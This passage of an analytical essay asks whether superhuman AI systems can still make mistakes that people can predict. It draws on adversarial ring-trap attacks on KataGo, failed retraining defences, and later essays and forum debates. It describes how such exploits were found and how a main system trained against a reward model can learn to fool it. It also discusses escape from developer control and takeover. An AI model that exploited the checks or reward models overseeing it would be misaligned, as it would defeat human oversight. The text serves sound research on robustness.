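Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur whom the paper calls a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap unaided. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

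Other people have since used the trap against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trap is a general plan that a player can adapt to each game, so they did not have to memorise a sequence of moves.

### Why rings confuse the network

Wu suggested that information travels through KataGo's network somewhat as it would travel around the ring, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to a point already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

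KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer updates each point of the board mainly from the points close to it. A simplified rule shows how a local method of this kind could go wrong. Suppose each stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties of its own and sends each neighbouring stone $j$ the message

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\ne j} m_{k\to i},$$

where $k$ runs over the other neighbours of $i$ in the group. In other words, each stone passes on its own liberties plus everything it has heard from the other side. If the group branches like a tree, the messages start at the tips, and each stone hears of every liberty exactly once.

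A ring of stones has no ends, so the messages keep circulating. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and three liberties in total. After 40 steps, each stone has received the message for each liberty twice from each direction, so its total is 12 instead of 3.

Large rings are very rare in normal play, so a network that learns from games against itself can use a method that works only on trees and rarely lose because of it.

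Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They made pairs of positions that differed by as little as the colour of one stone. The difference completed or broke a ring but barely affected the real state of the game, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The shape of the group therefore matters, but this does not show that the network miscounts liberties. KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so a literal miscount is probably not the whole problem.

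Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused this weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With 32,768 visits per move, the program played at about the level of the best humans but was still vulnerable to the ring trap. Convolution therefore can't be the sole cause, though the other half of Wu's explanation could still be right, that a bad method for judging rings rarely leads to losses in self-play. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because the program only faces opponents that evaluate positions the way it does.

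### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trap was under way. The original adversary's win rate gradually fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games against a version that had trained this way for five months and used 4,096 visits per move.

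Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with this defence, along with two defences of their own. One was the transformer. For the other, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of a new attack (65,536 visits) | New adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
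|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The figures in the second column were measured at different visit counts. The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and its adversary was developed from the one Wang and colleagues had built. Training that adversary further against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer itself.

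All of the attacks in the table use rings. The rings differ in shape and position, but Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a human player, who could resist all of the attacks after learning to resist one. The defended programs did not generalise in this way. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take back what it needs because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits per move, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

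The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program with 512 visits, but only 4% with 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a larger supply of attacks might produce a much more robust program. Learning to resist attacks also made the program weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

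A network that combines the two designs may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested such a hybrid against the network that sets ring traps, which researchers call the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. Their own tests end with the May 2024 version of KataGo, which dates from when Wu's project had just begun to release larger networks.

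### Whether a human has beaten KataGo

Strong human players beat the strongest Go programs, which led some people to question whether the programs were superhuman at all. Tseng and colleagues cite an online essay that uses these wins as evidence that there are "(probably) no superhuman Go AIs".

One objection is that the credit belongs to the computer that found the strategy. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took computation equivalent to more than 2,200 days on one V100, a processor commonly used to train neural networks.

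However, Pelrine chose every move alone and won under the normal rules. Requiring players to invent their own strategies would rule out most wins by anyone, because human players have always learned from other people's games, and professionals now study with programs such as KataGo.

A better objection is that the contest was lopsided. Pelrine could study KataGo's weakness beforehand, while KataGo's network was fixed and did not learn between games. A human champion who had lost to the ring trap once would probably not lose to it 13 more times. The victories therefore show that a person can reliably beat this fixed program, but it could still be far better than people against opponents who don't know the trap.

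### Before and after the discovery

Whether KataGo counts as efficient depends on which of its errors Pelrine could predict, regardless of who deserves the credit, and that changed while the program stayed the same. Before seeing the adversary's games, Pelrine had no known way to pick out positions in which KataGo's estimates were badly wrong, so the program appeared efficient to Pelrine. Afterwards, Pelrine could create such positions at will, knowing that KataGo would overestimate its chances and fail to save its ring. The program then failed the tests of both epistemic and instrumental efficiency.

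KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was badly wrong against the early-passing trick. In a sample of 250 games played without search, the estimate was above 99.5% after KataGo's final move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. An observer could have cut the mean squared error from about 0.98 to 0.01 by replacing 99.5% with 1.2%, but would have had no reason to do so without knowing the trick.

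A standard proposed by Tseng and colleagues helps separate skill from knowledge. They call a system "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could find no moments when a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over, would consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo failed this standard even before anyone knew of the trap, because an amateur asked to move at the right moment would have saved the ring. Efficiency is an easier standard to meet, because human observers have to identify those moments themselves. Pelrine learned to identify them from the adversary's games.

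Claims of efficiency therefore need a date as well as an observer. Let $B_t$ be the set of rules that an observer knows at time $t$ for correcting a program's estimates. If the observer forgets nothing, then

$$B_t\subseteq B_{t'}\quad\text{whenever } t<t'.$$

As the set grows, a program that never changes can lose its efficiency relative to that observer but cannot regain it. So if years pass and nobody finds an exploit, that is weak evidence that none exists, especially if nobody has run a search designed to find one. Observers can also differ in what they know at the same moment. Wang and colleagues list misjudged rings among the known failures of Go programs but say they learned of the problem only from their adversary, so some programmers may have known part of it earlier.

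Developers can restore a program's efficiency relative to a particular observer by changing the program. After Wu added positions from two of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in early 2024, the attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. Someone who knew only those two attacks could no longer count on KataGo's mistakes, but Tseng and colleagues could after they trained another adversary.

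## The argument from fooled classifiers to superhuman agents

The failures of classifiers, chatbots and Go programs suggest an argument against the efficiency assumption:

1. Some AI systems are better than people, on average, at a particular task.
2. People can produce inputs on which those systems predictably err.
3. Being better than people on average therefore does not entail being efficient relative to them.
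4. Developers will make future superhuman agents in similar ways.
5. People should therefore not assume that those agents will be efficient.

The inference to line 3 is valid, because one counterexample refutes a general rule. Let $S(x)$ mean that system $x$ is better than people on average, and $E(x)$ that it is efficient relative to them. If at least one system is superior but inefficient, it is false that every superior system is efficient:

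$$\exists x\,[S(x)\wedge\neg E(x)]\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\forall x\,[S(x)\to E(x)].$$

KataGo is the clearest counterexample. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a system can usually outplay top professionals and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations.

The argument requires only that KataGo play better than humans on average, which it certainly does. Someone could still deny that KataGo is superhuman, because on Arbital's scale a "superhuman" AI always wins, and KataGo does not. Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked it, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with the question and that his team now qualifies the word with "typically".

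The inference to line 5 is inductive. Even if the other lines are true, future agents could be efficient, because they may differ from KataGo in a way that matters. Line 5 is only the claim that people who expect future agents to make no foreseeable mistakes need a better reason than high average performance. It is not a prediction that the agents will make such mistakes.

How much the evidence should move someone depends on what they thought capability would do. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that greater capability removes the mistakes people can predict, and let $F$ be the fact that people can still exploit some of the strongest systems. By Bayes' rule,

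$$\frac{P(H\mid F)}{P(\neg H\mid F)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid\neg H)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives $H$ a probability of 50% and expects the mistakes to fade gradually as systems improve. They might give $F$ a probability of 40% if $H$ is true and 80% if it is false. Learning $F$ should then lower their confidence in $H$ to 33%. If they instead expect the mistakes to vanish only above a threshold that no present system has reached, $F$ is equally likely whether or not $H$ is true, and their confidence can stay at 50%.

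If present systems are too primitive to be evidence against $H$, as the second position holds, they are also too primitive to be evidence for it. Defenders of efficiency often cite chess programs as a precedent, so they need to explain why chess counts as evidence and Go does not.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo

Yudkowsky faced a similar problem in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he took the early games as an illustration of instrumental efficiency. Professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. He laughed at the idea, applying Arbital's reasoning about chess programs' surprising moves to AlphaGo's.

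AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He used the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a program is partly superhuman but a human learner can still understand its flaws and sometimes beat it. He wrote that this stage might be wider than he had thought.

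Yudkowsky kept the full claim for chess, where he believed that programs had left the stage of buggy superhuman play years before. He also wrote that such play arises in general AI only if the AI has little or no ability to improve itself. He expected people to know for sure about Go within a few years, once they had debugged and unambiguously superhuman programs to study. Nearly seven years later, Go programs were far ahead of any human in ordinary play, but Pelrine was still beating them with the ring trap, so the buggy stage has lasted a long time, at least in Go.

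### Whether chosen inputs belong to the domain

Efficiency is always relative to a domain, so a defender of the assumption can say that altered photographs lie outside the domain in which the classifier was superhuman. The comparison between the networks and human annotators used ordinary photographs. On this view, lines 1 and 2 of the argument are about different tasks, so the classifier is not a counterexample.

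For many image attacks, this is a fair reading of what the benchmark measured. It does not work for Go, where the rules define the domain and the ring trap uses only legal moves. A defender could narrow the domain to positions that arise in ordinary play. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer about the attack, KataGo's author estimates that vulnerable large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. But each player chooses half the moves, so an opponent who wants a rare position can often bring it about.

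Limiting the assumption to inputs that nobody chose to cause an error also makes it less useful. People invoke efficiency to argue that no human trick would outwit a superintelligence, but a trick is an input that someone chose because it causes an error, so the narrower assumption cannot support that conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that the odd behaviour of jailbroken chatbots indicates how a smarter AI might act in a new environment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer that these cases show little about superintelligent AIs, because there is no reason to expect such AIs to face adversarially selected inputs in their environments.

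FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that a highly capable AI would attract attackers such as states, which may have their own AI systems to help. Training can also exploit an AI system's mistakes without any attacker. Developers often train one AI system to get high scores from another, called a reward model, that stands in for human judges. The training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model rates highly by mistake.

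### Whether an agent would notice the mistake

An agent might notice that it keeps making the same error, which a fixed classifier cannot do. Several people made this point in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, an online discussion of Pelrine's wins. One commenter wrote that human experts would remember or hear about any strategy that reliably beat them, so it would soon stop working. Another thought that a person would also try to work out what they had misunderstood.

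Current systems are only a partial test of this defence. KataGo looks ahead and some chatbots reason before they answer, which has made exploits rarer but has not eliminated them. But neither normally updates itself after a defeat, so we can infer little from these results about an agent that does.

People remember their defeats but still fall for some tricks repeatedly. Commenters in the same discussion mention con artists, cult recruiters and abusive relationships, where a person may not adapt even after being manipulated the same way many times. An agent that learned faster than people would still have to fail at least once to learn a trick it could not foresee, and that failure would count against its efficiency if people had predicted it. One failure matters little in a board game, but it could be a disaster for an agent that runs a power grid. Attackers can also feed misleading data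 to an agent that learns during use, according to the FAR.AI essay.

In an online exchange about AI risk, two participants disagreed about whether highly capable agents could remain epistemically inefficient. One found it implausible that a competent agent would stay overconfident about everything, because general overconfidence shows up in many kinds of experiment and a person who had made the mistake several times would correct it.

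The other participant agreed that an agent could become efficient on any given class of questions. To estimate how likely patients with certain symptoms are to have a certain blood-test result, for example, it could collect past cases, measure its own errors and build a correction. But it would have to do this for one class of questions after another, and the participant described three situations in which people might still do better:

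- The truth costs the agent more to find out than it costs people, perhaps because checking it requires good vision.
- People need fewer examples to notice that a particular type of question is going wrong.
- The agent could have checked its estimates but never spent the resources, and then a change in the world made the question important.

KataGo's misjudgement of rings, which were rare in its training games, fits the last two descriptions.

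The same participant guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs able to do very dangerous things would be much worse than people at learning from mistakes. The opponent accepted that such an AI might be inefficient in some domains but doubted that anyone could say which simple mistakes it would make. This seriously limits the argument from fooled classifiers. An error violates efficiency only if someone can identify it in advance, and people may be right to expect some blind spots in a future agent without being able to name one.

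### Whether a capable system would repair itself

Yudkowsky's remark about self-improvement suggests another defence, that a sufficiently capable system would find and fix its own flaws. Gleave partly agrees. In a discussion of the FAR.AI essay, he wrote that if robustness is achievable in practice, he expects transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy) to eventually improve itself until it is robust. The period in which an AI is dangerous but still exploitable might then be short.

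*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives subjective probabilities for when researchers or AI systems will solve the problem:

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The case for a late solution is partly economic. Once much of the world's output depends on vulnerable AI, companies and governments will have strong reasons to pay for repairs, and AI systems may do some of the research. The essay compares this with cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and broke the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 by 1999. Its successor, adopted by the US government in 2001, had withstood intense study when the essay appeared.

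The argument that AI systems will never become robust is that better AI also helps attackers. The systems of 2040 would probably resist the attacks of 2020, but perhaps not those that people or machines invent in between. The essay treats it as a serious possibility that even superintelligent systems cannot become robust. They might then exploit each other often, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that they could not attack one another.

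None of these figures is a probability that future agents will be efficient. The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that definition, robustness could be solved even if an attacker could permanently trick a system into giving away 10% more in every trade, which no efficient agent would do. Robustness might also remain unsolved only because AI systems can exploit each other. If people could not exploit them, those systems might still be efficient relative to people.

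The Go results show how hard repair can be, although it was people who attempted the repairs. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared Wu's retraining of KataGo to "squeezing a balloon", which only moves the bulge. In 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* left open whether KataGo had nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training would remove, or so many errors that a new exploit would always remain. Later attacks on defended versions favour the second possibility, although most were variations on the ring trap.

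The Go research supports the self-repair defence in one respect, because the adversary that exposed KataGo's weakness was a poor Go player. Finding a flaw therefore does not require an agent stronger than the one that has it. An agent with a copy of itself and enough computing power could run the same kind of search. It would then need to generalise from the flaws it found, which KataGo failed to do even after nine rounds of training against new attacks.

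The defence also applies only to agents that can change themselves and have had time to do so. Developers will build and supervise less capable systems first, and the defence gives no reason to think those systems will be efficient.

### What an exploit costs to find

Wang and colleagues could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which no human champion would agree to. A defender of the assumption can therefore argue that exploits found through heavy search or unlimited attempts will not be available against a real opponent.

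A commenter in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* imagined testing a human professional the way the Go AI was tested. A program plays the professional, then travels back in time and plays the same person again, millions of times, and a strong amateur studies the games. The amateur might well find a blind spot that the professional had never noticed. If so, people seem harder to exploit partly because nobody can reset them. The original poster doubted that another person could easily learn such a trick.

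In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, its writer compared the search for the ring trap to preparing for a chess match against Magnus Carlsen with a computer. Another commenter replied that the comparison is doubtful if the computer has trained on millions of queries to a perfect simulation of Carlsen. The defence that such exploits are hard to find therefore depends on whether attackers could get a similar simulation of their target.

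Attackers can often get similar access to commercial AI. A company may serve millions of customers with copies of one model, and an attacker can pay to query it like anyone else. Attacks computed on public models also transfer to private ones. Sometimes a person can adapt an exploit with little searching. According to the FAR.AI essay, a Go player on the team learned to beat Leela Zero frequently after a few games of trial and error.

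The defence is stronger for an agent that people cannot copy, reset or question at will, such as one that has escaped its developers' control. The price of searching for a weakness also matters. The search that found the ring trap used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. Nobody knows whether the share would be similar for other models, but if it were the same for a model that cost $1 billion to train, the search would cost about $140 million, which a state could afford but most criminals could not.

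One commenter gave what they called the usual response to such results, that an AI does not need to withstand attacks computed from its own internals to take over the world. This defends the concern about AI, but not the assumption that superhuman AI makes no mistakes humans can predict. The original poster replied that the weakness is still some evidence, though inconclusive, that current methods produce something worse than human intelligence, which would make a takeover less likely.

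The FAR.AI essay discussed a similar view in 2023, that machine-learning systems offer only "a facsimile of intelligence" and transformative AI is decades away. Progress since then is some evidence against this view. Chatbots are still vulnerable to altered pictures, but whatever causes that weakness has not prevented large gains in their general ability.

### Whether anything could refute the assumption

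Defenders of the assumption excuse failed systems on the grounds that the inputs were outside the system's domain, it could not learn, it could not repair itself, or the attacker had unrealistic access. If defenders can always say that an exploited system was not advanced enough, no failure could disprove the assumption.

Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They are criticizing a different claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that AIs trained with current methods will have alien goals, but the same standard can be applied to efficiency.

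Arbital deliberately leaves the word "advanced" informal, so that nobody can dismiss an AI that is doing something momentous because it fails to meet a definition. This makes it easier to accuse the argument of equivocation. A commenter there complained that the discussion seemed to equivocate between extremely powerful agents and agents of intermediate ability, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An argument that justifies efficiency for the powerful agents and then applies it to the intermediate ones would be invalid.

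The best reply is that the assumption applies only to AIs above a certain threshold of ability, which KataGo does not meet. Yudkowsky's entry defining superintelligence requires performance that is optimal, or better than all humans by a significant margin, in every cognitive domain, and KataGo only plays Go. The entry dates from June 2016 or earlier, so defenders did not raise the threshold to escape the Go results. Arbital's scale also allowed for an AI that was far better than people but had strange weak spots.

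But the claim about water is testable because people can measure temperature without checking for bubbles. Testing the efficiency assumption requires a similar measure of capability that does not depend on whether anyone has exploited the system. If the only sign that an agent has passed the threshold is that nobody can predict its mistakes, the assumption is true by definition and has no bearing on which agents developers will build.

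Critics of efficiency can make the same mistake in reverse. The FAR.AI essay divides defences against adversarial attack into those that attackers have broken and those that "have not yet attracted concerted effort". Any system that remains unbroken can be put in the second group. Critics can make the claim that all current systems are exploitable testable only by specifying how much effort attackers may use.

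### Tests to agree on beforehand

Both sides could commit themselves in advance to what certain measurements would show:

| Measurement | Result in favour of the assumption | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours needed to find an exploit, for equal spending on defences | Rise steeply with capability | Stay level or fall |
| Examples a system needs before it resists new versions of an exploit | Fall to the number a person needs, or lower | Stay far above that number |
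| Exploits that people find after the system has searched for its own | Dwindle to none | Persist as capability grows |

The effort measurement has to separate capability from defences, because companies often improve both at once. Let $T$ be the typical time a skilled attacker needs, $C$ a capability score that does not depend on exploits, and $D$ the amount spent on defences. Researchers could then fit

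$$\log T=a+b\,C+c\,D$$

to results from many systems, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The assumption suggests that $b$ is well above zero. A large $c$ with $b$ near zero would mean that resistance comes from the defences. The evidence on jailbreaks leans that way so far, since general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

The FAR.AI essay also proposes comparing how quickly robustness and ordinary performance improve as systems get larger. The gap between the average case and the worst case will widen if robustness improves more slowly, and may close if it improves faster.

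Researchers could measure whether a system recognises an exploit by showing it a few examples and then attacking it with new variations. KataGo did badly against new variations of the ring trap, even after training on many examples. If a more general system needed only one or two examples, that would be good evidence for the defence that an agent would notice its mistakes.

The bias-correction argument depends on an agent that foresees every error people can foresee. Researchers could test this by having a system search for its own exploits. They could give it a copy of itself and a fixed computing budget, let it repair whatever it found, and then give human teams a fixed number of hours to find more with their usual tools. Each reliable exploit the teams found would be an error that people could predict and the system had missed.

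Chess would also be a good test, because Yudkowsky explicitly claimed that even the smartest human could not see a flaw in machine play with the naked eye. In its essay, FAR.AI proposes attacking Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained much like the Go programs. It expects chess to be harder to exploit, since search with hand-written rules is already enough for superhuman play. If a person did learn a repeatable way to beat the strongest chess programs, defenders of the assumption would lose their best precedent.

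None of these tests would settle what a superintelligence can do, because they measure trends among weaker systems. Their results could still count as evidence against a defender's view.

### Two uses of the assumption

People use the efficiency assumption both as a cautionary rule that developers should not rely on an AI's blunders for safety and as a prediction that the AI will not blunder.

The evidence from fooled systems can change predictions about future agents more than it changes decisions about safety plans. Suppose it raises someone's estimate that people will find a usable blunder in a future agent from 1% to 20%. A safety plan that works only if they find one still has at least an 80% chance of failing, so the developers should still reject it. But a prediction that people will find no such blunder now has a 20% chance of being wrong, up from 1%.

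Another argument supports the rule of caution but not the prediction. An exploit protects people only if they know of it before they need it and the agent has not already fixed the flaw. A plan that relies on an exploit could therefore fail even if the agent had many flaws.

Exploits can still be useful for safety. One commenter on the FAR.AI essay suggested that people could jailbreak an AI into revealing that it had already hacked a server. In the discussion of Pelrine's wins, another commenter thought that weaknesses in a superintelligence might serve as a "third-line" defence. Both proposals fit the rule of caution as long as people have other protection. Gleave agreed that adversarial tests might give an early warning.

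Adversarial examples most weaken the general prediction that no human trick could work on an AI that outperforms people. Outperforming people on average cannot justify that prediction without further evidence that the AI learns or repairs itself. Adversarial examples weaken the prediction much less when it is used only to reject a forecast that an AI will overlook one obvious option.

Relying on the prediction can itself be unsafe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* focuses mainly on the risk from "helper" systems, such as reward models, which developers use to train or check a more powerful main system. If developers assume that because a helper performs well on average, it makes no exploitable errors, the main system may learn to satisfy the helper without doing what people want. The essay rates this risk as high when the helper's judgements supply the training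 signal. It rates the risk as low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system, because training then does not directly reward the main system for fooling the helper.

A commenter on the essay thought this worry was overstated, arguing that the helper only has to be right about what the main system is currently doing, not about every possible input, and that people can correct it at regular intervals. Weak robustness would then mean that training needs more human feedback, but it would not ruin training. Someone who replied partly agreed but warned that the extra feedback might grow exponentially if people had to correct most of the errors one by one.

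The essay favors training methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers. Developers could use several different kinds of helpers, so that an exploit for one would be less likely to fool them all. Whenever the main system exploited a helper, they could also return the system to an earlier version, correct the helper and resume training. The helper would then only have to avoid falling repeatedly for the same attack, rather than withstand every new one.
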